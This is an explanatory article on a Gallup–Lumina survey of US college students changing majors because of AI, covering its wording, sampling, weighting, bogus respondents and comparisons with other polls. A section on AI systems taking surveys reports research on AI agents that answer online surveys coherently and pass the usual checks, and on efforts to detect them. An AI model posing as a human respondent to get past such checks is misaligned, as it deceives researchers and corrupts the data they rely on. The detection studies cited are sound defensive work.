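# The Gallup–Lumina survey on college students changing majors because of AI

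## What did Gallup and Lumina ask, and what did students answer?

On 2 April 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation published a survey of US college students about artificial intelligence (AI). Of the students surveyed, 47% had thought at least "a fair amount" about changing their major because of AI, and 16% said they had already changed. The students answered in October 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT brought AI systems that write text and computer code into general use.

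Fortune (2026) describes Lumina as a nonprofit that works to get more people into education after high school. Since 2020, Lumina and Gallup have run the State of Higher Education study, a yearly survey of US adults without a college degree. Earlier rounds dealt largely with cost, stress and the reasons people give for leaving college or never starting. For instance, in Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2025* (2025), 31% of people who had left a program said emotional stress led them to leave.

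Gallup and Lumina published the AI results from the 2026 round in a separate 14-page report, *AI in Higher Education: Widespread Use, Unclear Rules*, and Gallup published two short articles alongside it. Majors were a fairly small part of the announcement, which was mostly about students' use of AI for coursework and their colleges' rules about it. Price (2026) reproduced the announcement's text in *Most College Students Use AI, Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies*. According to Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*, 57% of the students used AI in their coursework at least weekly.

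### Majors and degrees in the United States

A US college student earns a degree by completing a set amount of coursework. Part of it is in a major, such as nursing, accounting or computer science, and the rest is general requirements and electives. Many colleges let students enroll before they choose a major, and students can change majors later if the new department accepts them and they can fit in its required courses. Changing majors is an ordinary option in the United States, but a question about it would make little sense to most students in countries where applicants commit to one subject before they start.

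An associate degree takes about two years of full-time study, usually at a community college, a public college with low fees and few entry requirements. Some associate programs prepare students for a particular occupation, while others cover the first half of a bachelor's degree, which takes about four years. Gallup also reports results for students in "vocational" programs, which Zhang and Johnson describe in *AI has students rethinking their majors* as preparation for specific trades and other hands-on careers.

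### Who answered, and when

For the 2026 round, Gallup surveyed just over 14,000 adults aged 18 to 59 who had a high school diploma or its equivalent but no college degree. *Valued but Out of Reach* (2026), Gallup's main report on the round, divides them into three groups: 6,010 people enrolled in a program, 5,052 who had left one without finishing and 3,000 who had never enrolled. Gallup excluded 2,209 of the enrolled people from the AI results because they were working toward certificates or industry certifications. The remaining 3,801 were degree students, with 1,433 pursuing an associate degree and 2,368 a bachelor's degree.

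These students answered online between 2 and 31 October 2025. Gallup recruited them from an opt-in panel of people who had signed up to take online surveys, and weighted the answers to match national demographics.

The survey excluded people who already held a degree, such as graduate students and those who had finished an associate degree and moved to a four-year college for a bachelor's. It took place in October, early in the US academic year, when first-year students had been in college for only a few weeks. Any of them who reported having "already changed" majors may have been thinking of plans they made before they arrived.

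The 47% figure also comes from a single round of the survey. Gallup has asked enrolled adults since 2020 whether they have considered leaving their program, and the share saying yes rose from 34% that year to 41% in 2022, then fell to 33%. But Gallup gives no earlier figure for changing major because of AI, so *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) implies a trend that one round of answers cannot establish.

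### The wording of the questions

Zhang and Johnson print the closest published version of the main question. It asks students how much thought, if any, they have given to switching to another major or field, and names "the impact AI might have" as the reason. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) paraphrases the reason more specifically, as AI's possible effect "on the job market or on specific industries". Charts often shorten questions to fit, so Axios' longer version may be closer to what students read.

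Both versions use a neutral word for AI's influence. A student who fears that AI will take over entry-level programming can answer "a great deal", and so can a student who wants to leave history for computer science because AI companies are hiring. *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US policy research organization, criticizes Gallup for asking whether AI had shaped students' choices but not how. Press accounts have tended to add a motive. Shibu writes that the 16% changed major because they think AI is reducing the number of entry-level jobs, a more specific reason than any in Gallup's published description of the result.

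The headline figure of 47% combines the 14% of students who had thought about changing majors "a great deal" and the 33% who had thought about it "a fair amount". The remaining 53% had thought about it less than that or not at all. Some of the coverage used stronger language. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* refers to "serious thought", and Shibu to students who had "thought deeply". The press's phrase "seriously considered" suits the 14% better than the 47%, because a student who thought about changing a few times during a semester could honestly answer "a fair amount" without having come close to a decision. Even Gallup wrote, in a one-line summary on its website, that AI had "influenced their choice of major" for bachelor's students, although these students had reported thinking about a change.

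Gallup describes the 16% as students who had already changed their major or field of study because of AI's potential impact, but does not explain in its article how this group relates to the 47%. EIG treats the two groups as separate, reporting that 42% of bachelor's students had reconsidered their degree choice and that "another 16 percent" had already changed. These figures can't be added together, because the 42% covers only bachelor's students and the 16% covers all students. Among bachelor's students, 13% had changed. The groups also probably overlap. If every student answered both questions, many of those who had changed because of AI would presumably also say that they had thought about it.

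Among associate students, 19% had changed major because of AI, but only 15% had thought about changing "a great deal". If they all answered both questions, at least 4% of associate students changed major because of AI without having thought about it a great deal. Perhaps some changes of major are fairly casual, or perhaps some students who had already changed took the question to be about changing again. Poets&Quants for Undergrads quotes a passage of the full report in which Gallup and Lumina refer to students who are considering a change but "have not yet done so", which fits the second explanation. Either way, adding 47% and 16% does not show that AI has unsettled 63% of students.

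### Who had considered changing

The table below combines the figures that Gallup, Axios and Poets&Quants for Undergrads reported. A dash marks the fields for which these articles give no figure for students who had changed.

| Group | Considered changing because of AI | Changed because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 47% | 16% |
| Associate degree | 56% | 19% |
| Bachelor's degree | 42% | 13% |
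| Men | 60% | 21% |
| Women | 38% | 12% |
| Vocational | 71% | 26% |
| Technology | 70% | 25% |
| Business | 54% | – |
| Humanities | 54% | – |
| Engineering | 52% | – |
| Health care | 34% | – |
| Natural sciences | 34% | – |

The overall 47% is the average of the two degree groups, once each group counts in proportion to its size:

(1,433 × 56% + 2,368 × 42%) ÷ 3,801 = 47.3%

The same calculation gives 13.8% for "a great deal", which 15% of associate students and 13% of bachelor's students chose. That is in line with the published 14%. For students who had changed majors, it gives 15.3%, slightly below the published 16%. Rounding in the two inputs, together with Gallup's weighting, can explain a gap of that size.

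Coverage of the survey often gave the bachelor's figure, 42%, as the figure for all students, which is 47%. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* opens with the 42% and never states the 47%, which may have caused the confusion. Shibu writes that roughly 42% of college students had thought about changing, but that figure leaves out associate students, who were more likely to have done so. Zhang and Johnson correctly apply the 42% to bachelor's students, as does Fortune (2026) in a June article on a Goldman Sachs report that cites the survey. Black Enterprise's *Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Way Students Pick College Majors* gives "nearly 30%" of undergraduates in certain fields and a sample of over 5,000 students at major universities. Neither number matches anything Gallup published about these questions, and the respondents were individual members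 of a survey panel, more than a third of them associate students.

The gap between men and women is 22 percentage points, wider than the 14-point gap between the degree groups. Some of it may come from field of study, since more men study technology, which is near the top of the table, and more women study health care, which is near the bottom. Some may come from familiarity with AI, which 27% of men and 17% of women used daily for coursework, according to Gallup. Gallup's articles don't give results for men and women within the same field, which would be needed to separate these explanations. Field of study may also explain some of the gap between the degree groups, because vocational programs are more common at the associate level.

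Vocational and technology programs rank well above the other fields. Business, humanities and engineering come next, within two percentage points of one another, and health care and the natural sciences are at the bottom. Five of the seven fields are above 50% but the total is 47%, so health care, the natural sciences and the fields missing from the table must make up a good part of the sample. Axios and Poets&Quants for Undergrads give no figure for the social sciences, one of the missing fields, although they are important in the results for students who changed majors.

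Reports differ on humanities students. Shibu lists them, along with students in health care and the natural sciences, as the least likely to change major because of AI. But Axios reports that 54% of humanities students had considered it, the same share as in business, and Poets&Quants for Undergrads also puts the figure above half. Digital Watch's *Gallup finds AI is shaping some college students’ academic choices* likewise groups humanities with business and engineering. The 54% figure is therefore much better supported as the share who had considered changing. Shibu's source may have been referring to students who had actually changed major, and there could be few of those in the humanities.

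Two accounts of the results differ on the natural sciences. Poets&Quants for Undergrads gives 34% for both the natural sciences and health care. Zhang and Johnson break the same results down by answer. In both fields, 9% answered "a great deal", and another 25% in health care and 27% in the natural sciences answered "a fair amount". These figures add up to 34% for health care but 36% for the natural sciences. Rounding alone can't explain the difference, so one of the accounts contains a small mistake. Both rank the fields in the same order.

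Vocational students were the most likely to have considered changing because of AI (71%). Zhang and Johnson point out that many young people nevertheless regard the trades as relatively "AI-proof" and that enrollment in welding, construction and mechanical programs has risen. The high figure may be partly because some students had considered changing while in another program and then moved into a vocational one. Assuming that all the vocational students who had changed because of AI (26%) are also among the 71% gives an upper limit on this effect. Without them, 45 of the remaining 74 in every hundred had considered a change, or 61%. The same calculation gives 60% for technology students and 37% for students as a whole. Recent arrivals could therefore account for part of the high figures in both fields, but a large difference remains among students who had not moved.

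### Who had changed, and in which direction

Gallup's results by field group students by their major at the time of the survey, so those who had already changed majors are counted under their new one. Axios reports that 25% of technology students had changed major because of AI. Those students are in technology now, having come from another field or from a different technology major. The figure doesn't measure how many students left technology, since someone who moved from computer science to nursing is counted under health care.

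The reported destinations are consistent with this reading. According to Shibu, 13% of the students who changed because of AI moved into technology. Since 16% of all students had changed, about 2% of all students moved into technology, or roughly 79 of the 3,801 in the sample. If these 79 are the 25% of technology students who had changed, the sample includes about 316 technology students, or 8% of the total, which is a believable size for the field.

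Axios more naturally interprets the figures for vocational (26%) and technology programs (25%) as shares of the students in each field, just as the 21% for men is a share of men. Poets&Quants for Undergrads instead writes that students who had switched because of AI "were most likely to be enrolled in" these programs. Read literally, this would mean that a quarter of everyone who switched is now in technology, almost double the 13% that Shibu reports.

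The 25% figure does not show whether technology gained or lost students because of AI. In the example, 79 of the 316 technology students had moved into the field because of AI, and the other 237 had not changed majors because of AI. If 20 other students had left technology because of AI, the field would have grown from 257 students to 316. If 150 had left, it would have shrunk from 387 to 316. In both cases, 25% of current technology students would report having changed majors because of AI. (The example leaves aside students who moved for other reasons or within technology.) Telling growth from decline requires knowing which major each student left, but the published results on movers cover only where they went.

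The social sciences were the most common destination, ahead of technology. Shibu reports that 26% of those who changed moved into the social sciences and 17% into business. Because 26% is the largest share but far from a majority, the article overstates the result when it says "Most moved into the social sciences". Technology, the social sciences and business together account for 56% of the moves. Among all students, about 4% had moved into the social sciences because of AI and a little under 3% into business.

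If vocational and technology programs have the highest shares of students who changed because of AI, the share in the social sciences must be below 25%. About 158 people in the sample moved into the social sciences, so the field would need more than 630 students, or about one in six of everyone surveyed. That is possible if Gallup counts psychology and related subjects as social sciences, but it suggests that the category is broad and that the figure doesn't necessarily show a rush into sociology and political science.

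Courtney Brown, a vice president at Lumina, told Business Insider in remarks quoted by Shibu that students are "moving in both directions" when it comes to technology. Brown said some move in because they see opportunity in AI, while others leave because they worry about disruption. In a passage of the full report quoted by Poets&Quants for Undergrads, Gallup and Lumina similarly suggest that AI may affect vocational and technology programs more than any others, "both positively and negatively". Brown's account of the motives is plausible, but the published answers do not separate students drawn by opportunity from those driven by worry.

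### AI as a reason for enrolling

Gallup also asked students why they had enrolled. Preparing for AI and other technological advances was an important reason for 14% of bachelor's students and 13% of associate students. Concern about AI's impact on the job market was a reason for 12% of both groups. The two groups gave nearly identical answers here, but they differed by 14 points on changing major.

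Gallup notes that gaining skills, higher pay and career fulfillment remain far more common reasons to enroll than AI. In the wider study, which includes certificate students, 67% of enrolled adults rated expected job opportunities as very important to staying in their program, but that was a different question, so the comparison is only rough. The AI results also capture only one side of the effect on enrollment, because the 3,801 students surveyed could not include people who decided against college because of AI.

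Gallup concludes that AI is "not yet the primary driver" of students' academic and enrollment decisions, though it calls the influence significant given how recently the technology entered the labor market. The evidence for this is firmer for enrollment, where AI can be compared with students' other reasons. For majors, Gallup's article doesn't rank AI against reasons like grades, cost or a loss of interest in the subject, and the conclusion rests mainly on the modest size of the 16%. Lumina had a different emphasis. Brown said in the April Fortune article that students change majors all the time, usually for many different reasons, but that it was "startling" that so many now named AI.

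## How reliable are the survey's figures?

The percentages in the Gallup–Lumina survey come from 3,801 members of an online panel. They describe US college students in general only if the panel's students resemble other students, answered honestly, and understood the questions in much the same way. These conditions matter far more for some results than for others.

### How Gallup built the sample

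Gallup used an opt-in panel belonging to Dynata, a survey company. The panel is "non-probability", meaning that nobody can calculate a given student's chance of being surveyed. For a random sample, researchers pick from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as all US home addresses, and know each address's chance of selection.

Gallup then weighted the answers by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region to match all US adults aged 18 to 59 who have a high school diploma but no college degree. It took the targets from the American Community Survey, a large yearly government survey. That population is much wider than current students and includes, for example, 50-year-old electricians who never went to college. The weighting suits the wider study, but it doesn't ensure that the 3,801 degree students match students nationwide.

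Pollsters weight a survey by counting some respondents more than others. Suppose half of all students are men, but only 40 of every 100 respondents are. The pollster counts each man 1.25 times (50 ÷ 40) and each woman 0.83 times (50 ÷ 60), so the two groups have equal influence. This corrects the result if the men in the panel think like other male students.

Now suppose they don't, and 60% of the panel's men have considered changing major, compared with 50% of all male students. The figure for women is 38% both in the panel and outside it. The true total is 44%, but the survey gives 46.8% before weighting and 49% after. Weighting has corrected the share of men but made the estimate worse, because it gave more influence to men who were unusual. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) describes the same effect in political polls that reach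 too few people with little education, where those who do answer are unusually interested in politics.

People who join online panels may well differ from other students in ways related to AI. They probably spend more time online, and more of them may be short of money or studying remotely. Gallup weights its results on six variables, which don't include field of study, year of study or type of college. The US government research office OPRE (2024) warns that weighting needs strong assumptions to remove this kind of bias, even when it is more sophisticated than Gallup's.

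The balance of men and women is a smaller worry. The published figures of 60% for men, 38% for women and 47% overall imply that men make up about 41% of the weighted student sample (41% × 60% + 59% × 38% ≈ 47%). That share is plausible because women are the majority at US colleges. If the true share of men were five points higher, the overall figure would rise by only about one point.

### Why the students' figures have no margin of error

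Gallup's report gives no margin of error for the student survey, though it gives one of ±1.4 percentage points for its survey of 5,933 college graduates. The graduates came from the Gallup Panel, whose members Gallup recruits at random, and the usual formula for a margin of error assumes random selection. Gallup doesn't explain the omission, but it is consistent with the rules of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. *AAPOR Required Disclosure Elements* calls for estimates of sampling error for probability samples, and Langer (2026) quotes an AAPOR statement that reporting such a margin for an opt-in sample "is misleading".

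Pollsters can still estimate the precision of an opt-in survey. Guidance from AAPOR (2016) describes four common methods, and Gallup gives a "credibility interval" of about ±2 points for 2,000 employers it recruited from another opt-in panel. Gallup could have given a similar figure for the students, but it would have been little help in judging whether panel members resemble other students.

A random sample of the same size gives a useful lower limit. The 95% margin of error is

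1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. For 3,801 students and a share near 50%, this comes to ±1.6 points. Weighting usually widens it a little. For a random panel survey of 3,488 people, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives ±1.8 points.

The margin is much wider for single fields. If the sample includes roughly 316 technology students, as the published results suggest, the 70% of them who had considered changing major would have a margin of about ±5 points, or closer to ±6 after weighting. Even these margins are a best case, because the formula covers only random sampling error. Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that pollsters should report a "total margin of error" that also covers problems like nonresponse, which a larger sample does not fix.

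### False answers in opt-in panels

Opt-in panels usually pay small rewards, which attract some people who click through surveys as fast as they can. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, then the center's head of survey methods, writes that someone with five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could make $30,000 a month from opt-in polls. The same person could make about $22 a month from Pew's panel, which nobody can sign up for and which sends members fewer than two surveys a month.

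Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared six online sources, with at least 10,000 interviews from each. Bogus respondents, Pew's term for people who make no effort to answer truthfully, made up about 4% to 7% of the widely used opt-in samples. They tended to choose positive answers rather than answer at random, so their errors did not cancel out.

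In a later study, Pew researchers put the same questions to 29,937 US adults in the summer of 2021 and checked the results against 28 facts known from government data, such as the share of adults receiving food stamps. The respondents were split about equally among three opt-in samples and three randomly recruited panels. The opt-in samples were wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average and the random panels by 2.6, according to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. For adults under 30, who include most college students, the average errors were 11.2 and 3.6 points.

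Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who say yes to almost everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all adults and 15% of those under 30 said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with about 1% in the random panels. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports that only 0.1% of US adults received three or four of the government benefits in the survey, but 15% to 18% of the under-30s in the opt-in samples said they did. In another opt-in survey by Pew Research Center, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

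Such answers can produce alarming news stories. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes an opt-in poll for The Economist in which one in five young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was a myth, a result that was almost certainly wrong.

Pew's researchers think it more likely that bogus respondents falsely claim to be young than that young people lie more in surveys. These respondents may do so to qualify for more surveys or because recent birth years come first in the menu. False ages also undermine weighting, which relies on respondents describing themselves accurately.

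*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), the most recent test, uses an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults from November 2024. The survey included trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social network that doesn't exist. In total, 18% answered yes to at least one trap question. Removing them cut the share of respondents who said yes to almost everything from 7% to 1%, but it reduced other signs of careless answering without eliminating them.

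Two of Mercer's results matter for the student survey. The traps caught men more often than women, by 9 points, possibly because "A man" was the first option in the gender question and careless respondents tend to choose from the top of a list. More reassuringly, the traps caught people with some college education less often than either graduates or people who had never been to college.

### AI systems taking surveys

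AI systems can now fill in online surveys on their own. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built one that gave coherent answers and passed the usual checks. Researchers disagree about how common such systems are in practice.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used five tests to detect AI agents on seven survey platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one test, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some who failed may have been humans who looked up or pasted in answers. Dynata was not among the platforms tested.

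Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found much less. They recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected AI at rates of 1% or less on all but Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where they detected 11% to 16%. Careless humans were a far bigger problem. Panels that recruit their own members gave better data than marketplaces that combine many sources. Prolific, a survey company that would gain from reassuring results, paid for the study. Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that outsiders cannot check the study because Prolific has not shared its detection tool.

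Both studies came after Gallup's fieldwork in October 2025, and neither tested Gallup's sample. The evidence gives little reason to think that AI wrote a large share of the students' answers, but a survey about AI may be especially sensitive to any AI-written answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, those who had failed the detection tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who had passed.

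### Could false answers have inflated the results?

The methodology statement in Gallup's main report does not mention trap questions or other screening, although panel companies usually run their own checks. The table shows how much false answers could affect the published 16%, by giving the share of genuine students who would have changed major because of AI under different assumptions.

| Careless respondents in the sample | Genuine share if half of them said they had changed | Genuine share if all of them said so |
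|---|---|---|
| 4% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| 8% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| 15% | 10.0% | 1.2% |

The bottom right-hand figure is an extreme case, since careless respondents don't all give the same answer. But moderate assumptions also lower the 16% by several points. The 16% could instead be too low if careless respondents mostly said no, but Pew's tests make that less likely.

The figure of 47% for students who had considered changing majors is more reliable, because false answers distort a common response less than a rare one. If 8% of the sample were careless and half of them chose "a great deal" or "a fair amount", the share among the other respondents would still be 47%. If all the careless respondents chose one of those answers, it would be 42%.

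The order of the answers on the screen could matter more. Mercer found that an option scored 7 points higher on average when it came first than when it came last, and 11 points higher among adults under 30. For scales, Mercer combined the top two answers, as Gallup's 47% does. If Gallup always listed "a great deal" first, this effect alone could have raised the 47% by several points.

False answers could also widen the gap between men and women. Suppose that the same share of genuine men and women had changed major, and that careless respondents made up 9 points more of the men than of the women, as in Mercer's trap test. The false gap would then be

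9 points × (share of careless respondents saying yes − share of genuine students saying yes)

If half of the careless respondents and 10% of the genuine students said yes, false answers would create a gap of 3.6 points between men and women. The published gap is 9 points (21% of men and 12% of women), so false answers could explain a good part of it. They would explain all of it only if every careless respondent said yes and no genuine student did.

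Careless answers can explain much less of the 22-point gap in considering a change (60% of men and 38% of women). Even if every careless respondent claimed to have considered one, that would create a gap of at most 9 points, so some of the difference is probably real. Men's heavier use of AI for coursework is a plausible cause, but that finding comes from the same panel and may have the same faults.

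### The case for opt-in panels

Random samples also have problems, mainly that few people respond. Enns and Marshall, who work for the survey firm Verasight, put the response rate of today's most rigorous random surveys at about 1.6% to 3.4%. Pew's panel of 3,488 people had a response rate of 86% among the members invited, but only 3% when counting everyone who declined to join or later left. The few who take part may differ from everyone else, much as members of an opt-in panel do.

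Enns and Marshall cite an analysis of 355 polls from the last two months of the 2020 presidential campaign, in which random samples had larger errors on average than opt-in ones. All 81 random samples overestimated Joe Biden's vote. They also object to Pew's 2021 comparison, because two of its three opt-in samples came at least partly from marketplaces and all three used simple quotas. They argue that better opt-in surveys exist and shouldn't be judged by the worst ones.

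These points are fair, even though Verasight has a commercial interest in making them. But they are a weaker defense of this survey, because predicting how adults will vote is different from measuring an uncommon experience among young people, a task opt-in panels do badly. Kennedy accepts that the two kinds of poll can give similar results for the opinions of all adults. Dutwin (2025), who runs a randomly recruited panel, likewise finds that opt-in samples often come close to national benchmarks but are less stable for groups such as adults under 30. Gallup also used ordinary demographic weighting, not the more sophisticated methods that Enns and Marshall recommend.

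A stronger defense of the opt-in sample is cost. Current students are a small part of the adult population, so finding 3,801 of them through random home addresses would be very expensive. Jerit and Barabas (2023) suggest asking whether an opt-in sample is fit for a particular purpose. Gallup's sample is reasonable for finding out whether many students are thinking about AI and which students think about it most, but it is much less suitable for estimating how many have changed majors.

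### What the wording leaves open

Some of the questions would have been hard for even honest students to answer accurately. The main question is how much they have thought about changing major because of AI's impact, so the wording itself suggests AI as the cause. A student who failed calculus, disliked the department and had also read about layoffs of programmers could honestly give AI as the reason. So could a student who changed for other reasons and only later came to think AI was one of them. The 16% therefore includes students for whom AI was one reason among several, and perhaps some who would have changed anyway.

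Gallup used a better design for a similar topic in the same round of the study. It asked students whether they had considered stopping their coursework "in the past six months", then showed those who said yes a list of reasons and let them select all that applied. Readers can therefore compare stress, mental health and cost as reasons. A similar pair of questions about majors would have let them compare AI with other reasons.

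As published, the questions about majors also don't specify a time period. A first-year student could look back on a few weeks of college and a fourth-year student on more than three years, and both count equally in the 16%, so it can't be read as the share of students who change majors because of AI each year.

The phrase "a fair amount" is vague, which affects comparisons between groups as well as the total. If men and women, or technology and nursing students, interpret it differently, some of the gaps between them come from that difference in interpretation rather than from behavior.

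Finally, because students did not say which way AI had pushed them, even exact percentages would not predict which departments will grow.

### Which results hold up

The large differences between fields are probably real. Seventy percent of technology students had considered changing major, compared with 34% in health care, a gap several times the likely sampling error. False answers have a larger effect on the figures for small groups. If 8% of the whole sample were careless and spread evenly over ten fields, each field would have about 30 of them, or roughly one in ten of the technology students. Even if all 30 said they had considered changing, the share among the other technology students would still be 67%. The share who had already changed is less certain, because if all 30 had reported a change, excluding them would lower it from 25% to 17%.

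Small differences between fields do not support a ranking. Vocational students (71%) and technology students (70%) are effectively tied, as are business, humanities and engineering students (52% to 54%). Among associate students, 19% said they had changed major, compared with 13% of bachelor's students. Chance alone would not usually produce a gap that large, but false answers could account for much of it.

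The survey supports the claim that a large minority of US college students, perhaps about half, had given some thought to changing their major because of AI, and that far fewer said they had done it. The 16% figure is only an estimate of the national share, so multiplying it by the number of US college students would give a falsely precise count. If Gallup repeats the questions with the same panel and wording, and the share of false answers stays about the same, the change between rounds could be more reliable than either figure alone.

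## Do other surveys find the same thing?

Other surveys from 2025 and 2026 found the same broad pattern as Gallup and Lumina. Many young people worry about AI's effect on jobs, and a large minority of students think about changing what they study, but far fewer have done so. The share of US students who reported changing major because of AI ranged from about 10% to 22%, compared with 16% in Gallup and Lumina's survey. Much of that spread may come from differences in how the questions were worded and which students were surveyed.

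### Worry about jobs

Harvard University's Institute of Politics (IOP) polls Americans aged 18 to 29 twice a year. In November 2025, a month after Gallup surveyed its students, the institute asked respondents how much of a threat, if any, AI posed to their job prospects. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025) found that 26% considered it a major threat and 33% a minor one. The combined 59% who saw AI as a threat exceeded the shares for outsourcing (48%) and immigration (31%). The polling company Ipsos drew the 2,040 respondents from a panel it recruits at random.

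Gecker and Sanders (2026), in *Meet a 20-year-old student who changed her major to marketing*, give a higher figure for students. They write that about 70% of college students see AI as a threat to their job prospects, and cite Harvard's 2025 poll. Neither the table of results nor the institute's summary, Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), gives a separate figure for college students on this question, so the 70% probably comes from a more detailed breakdown. It is plausible, because 16% of all respondents answered "don't know" and students may have been readier to give an opinion. But the poll reached only 324 students at four-year colleges. If the 70% covers just them, its margin of error is about ±7 points after allowing for weighting. On a related question, 45% of college students expected AI to take away opportunities, compared with 44% of everyone polled.

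Harvard's next poll also reported a 70% figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. In Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), 70% of 342 students at four-year colleges thought their classmates would have difficulty getting a permanent job after graduating. That question referred to the state of the economy and did not mention AI.

Gallup has also surveyed young people about AI with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education programs, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology. In February and March 2026, they surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 from Gallup's randomly recruited panel, reaching the youngest through their parents. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports that 42% agreed that AI made them anxious, while 22% agreed that it made them excited, a share that had fallen 14 points in a year.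 Among those with jobs, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37%. The published results don't cover changing majors, but they do show general unease about AI among people who weren't recruited through opt-in panels. Pew Research Center likewise reports that adults under 30 are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

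However, the groups that worry more about AI are not always more likely to consider changing major. In the November poll by Harvard IOP, 48% of young women and 40% of young men expected AI to take away opportunities. Yet in Gallup and Lumina's survey, men were more likely than women to have considered changing major. Men's heavier use of AI may partly explain this, but in the Walton survey only 28% of daily users said AI made them anxious, compared with 60% of people who never used it. If using AI leads more men to reconsider their majors, fear is probably not the main reason. Some men may want majors more closely related to AI, although false answers could also have inflated the men's figure.

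### Thinking about a change

The closest match to Gallup and Lumina's questions comes from SurveyMonkey, an online survey company that runs a quarterly poll on AI and jobs with the news channel CNBC. In its May round, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 29% of students were considering changing their field of study because of AI and another 10% had already done so, for a total of 39%.

Gallup's 47% is 8 points higher than SurveyMonkey's total, even though SurveyMonkey's explicitly includes students who had switched. Students may be more likely to say they have given "a fair amount" of thought to a change than to say they have considered one. SurveyMonkey's summary doesn't give the number of students, how the company found them or the exact wording of the question, so it is hard to say whether the difference is meaningful.

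In the August round, SurveyMonkey (2026) again reported 39%, this time for people in school who had considered changing their "field of study or coursework". The press claim that nearly one in three students are changing career plans probably comes from another August result, that 31% of people in school had changed the industry they were aiming for, or considered doing so, because of AI. For workers, SurveyMonkey splits the equivalent figure of 23% into 10% who had changed and 13% who had considered it. If students split the same way, only about 13% had changed their target industry.

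Results like these can also differ widely between rounds. The share of students who thought AI had made college less worthwhile was 62% in May and 33% in August, when another 30% thought it had made college more worthwhile. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in three months, so the answer options or the mix of students probably changed. The matching figures of 39% are therefore weak evidence that interest in changing fields held steady.

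Gallup and Lumina do not appear to have repeated their question since October 2025. GZERO Media (2026) described their results as "new polling" in August 2026, but the figures had been published in April.

SurveyMonkey's results provide some evidence on the direction of change, which Gallup's main question does not cover. Among people who had changed or considered changing industries because of AI, the most common destinations in August were technology, media and telecommunications (23%) and health care, education and social assistance (22%). Construction, skilled trades and utilities accounted for 12%. These figures include workers as well as students, but they support the view of Lumina's Courtney Brown that AI draws some people toward technology and drives others away.

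Students who are pessimistic about jobs also don't necessarily want to leave their field. In May, 66% of students in both the physical and the social sciences rated the job market as only fair or poor, about the same as in computer science (65%) and well above health sciences (48%). But in Gallup's survey, natural science students were among the least likely to have considered changing because of AI, and students who had changed most often moved to the social sciences. Some pessimistic students may also choose a field for reasons other than jobs. Gecker and Sanders interviewed Ava Lawless, a data science major who was considering studio art because, if she was going to be unemployed anyway, "I might as well do something I love".

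### Changes that students report

In February and March 2026, EAB (2026), a company that advises colleges on enrollment, surveyed 9,516 students who had started college in 2025. Roughly 10% said they had already changed their planned major because of concerns about AI's impact on their current path. EAB's wording is narrower than Gallup's because it covers only concerns and would miss a student who moved toward AI, but it is also broader because a first-year student can change a planned major without ever having enrolled in it.

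EAB has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells help with recruiting students. In its announcement, it tells colleges that AI is "upending the value equation" and that they must prove their worth. The 10% figure may still be right, and a larger one would presumably have served EAB better.

The highest figure is 22%, from *The AI Job Apocalypse Paradox*, a survey by Superhuman, which sells AI writing tools and was formerly called Grammarly. The survey asked students whether they had acted to avoid a possible "job apocalypse", which it defined as a shrinking of entry-level work as employers automate tasks or give them to AI, and 22% said they had changed their major or concentration (a specialty within a major). Axios' *The big college major rethink* gives the reason as "concerns about the job market", a phrase that leaves out both the apocalypse and AI.

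Talker Research, which ran the survey for Superhuman, questioned 2,000 people online between 29 June and 7 July 2026. The sample was non-probability, like Gallup's, but Talker did not weight the answers. Asia Business Daily reports that the sample included master's and doctoral students, whom Gallup left out. Superhuman's article recommends that colleges build AI into their teaching, which would benefit Superhuman because it sells AI tools.

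This question's wording could raise the result. The phrase "job apocalypse" may lead students to describe ordinary decisions as responses to a threat, and 34% said they were pursuing a degree or an additional degree to avoid it, although every respondent was already a student. The question also counts changes of concentration, which can be small. Only 12% had chosen a different career path, so at least 10% of the students had changed their major or concentration without reporting a new career path. Superhuman's 22% is therefore poor evidence that Gallup's 16% is too low.

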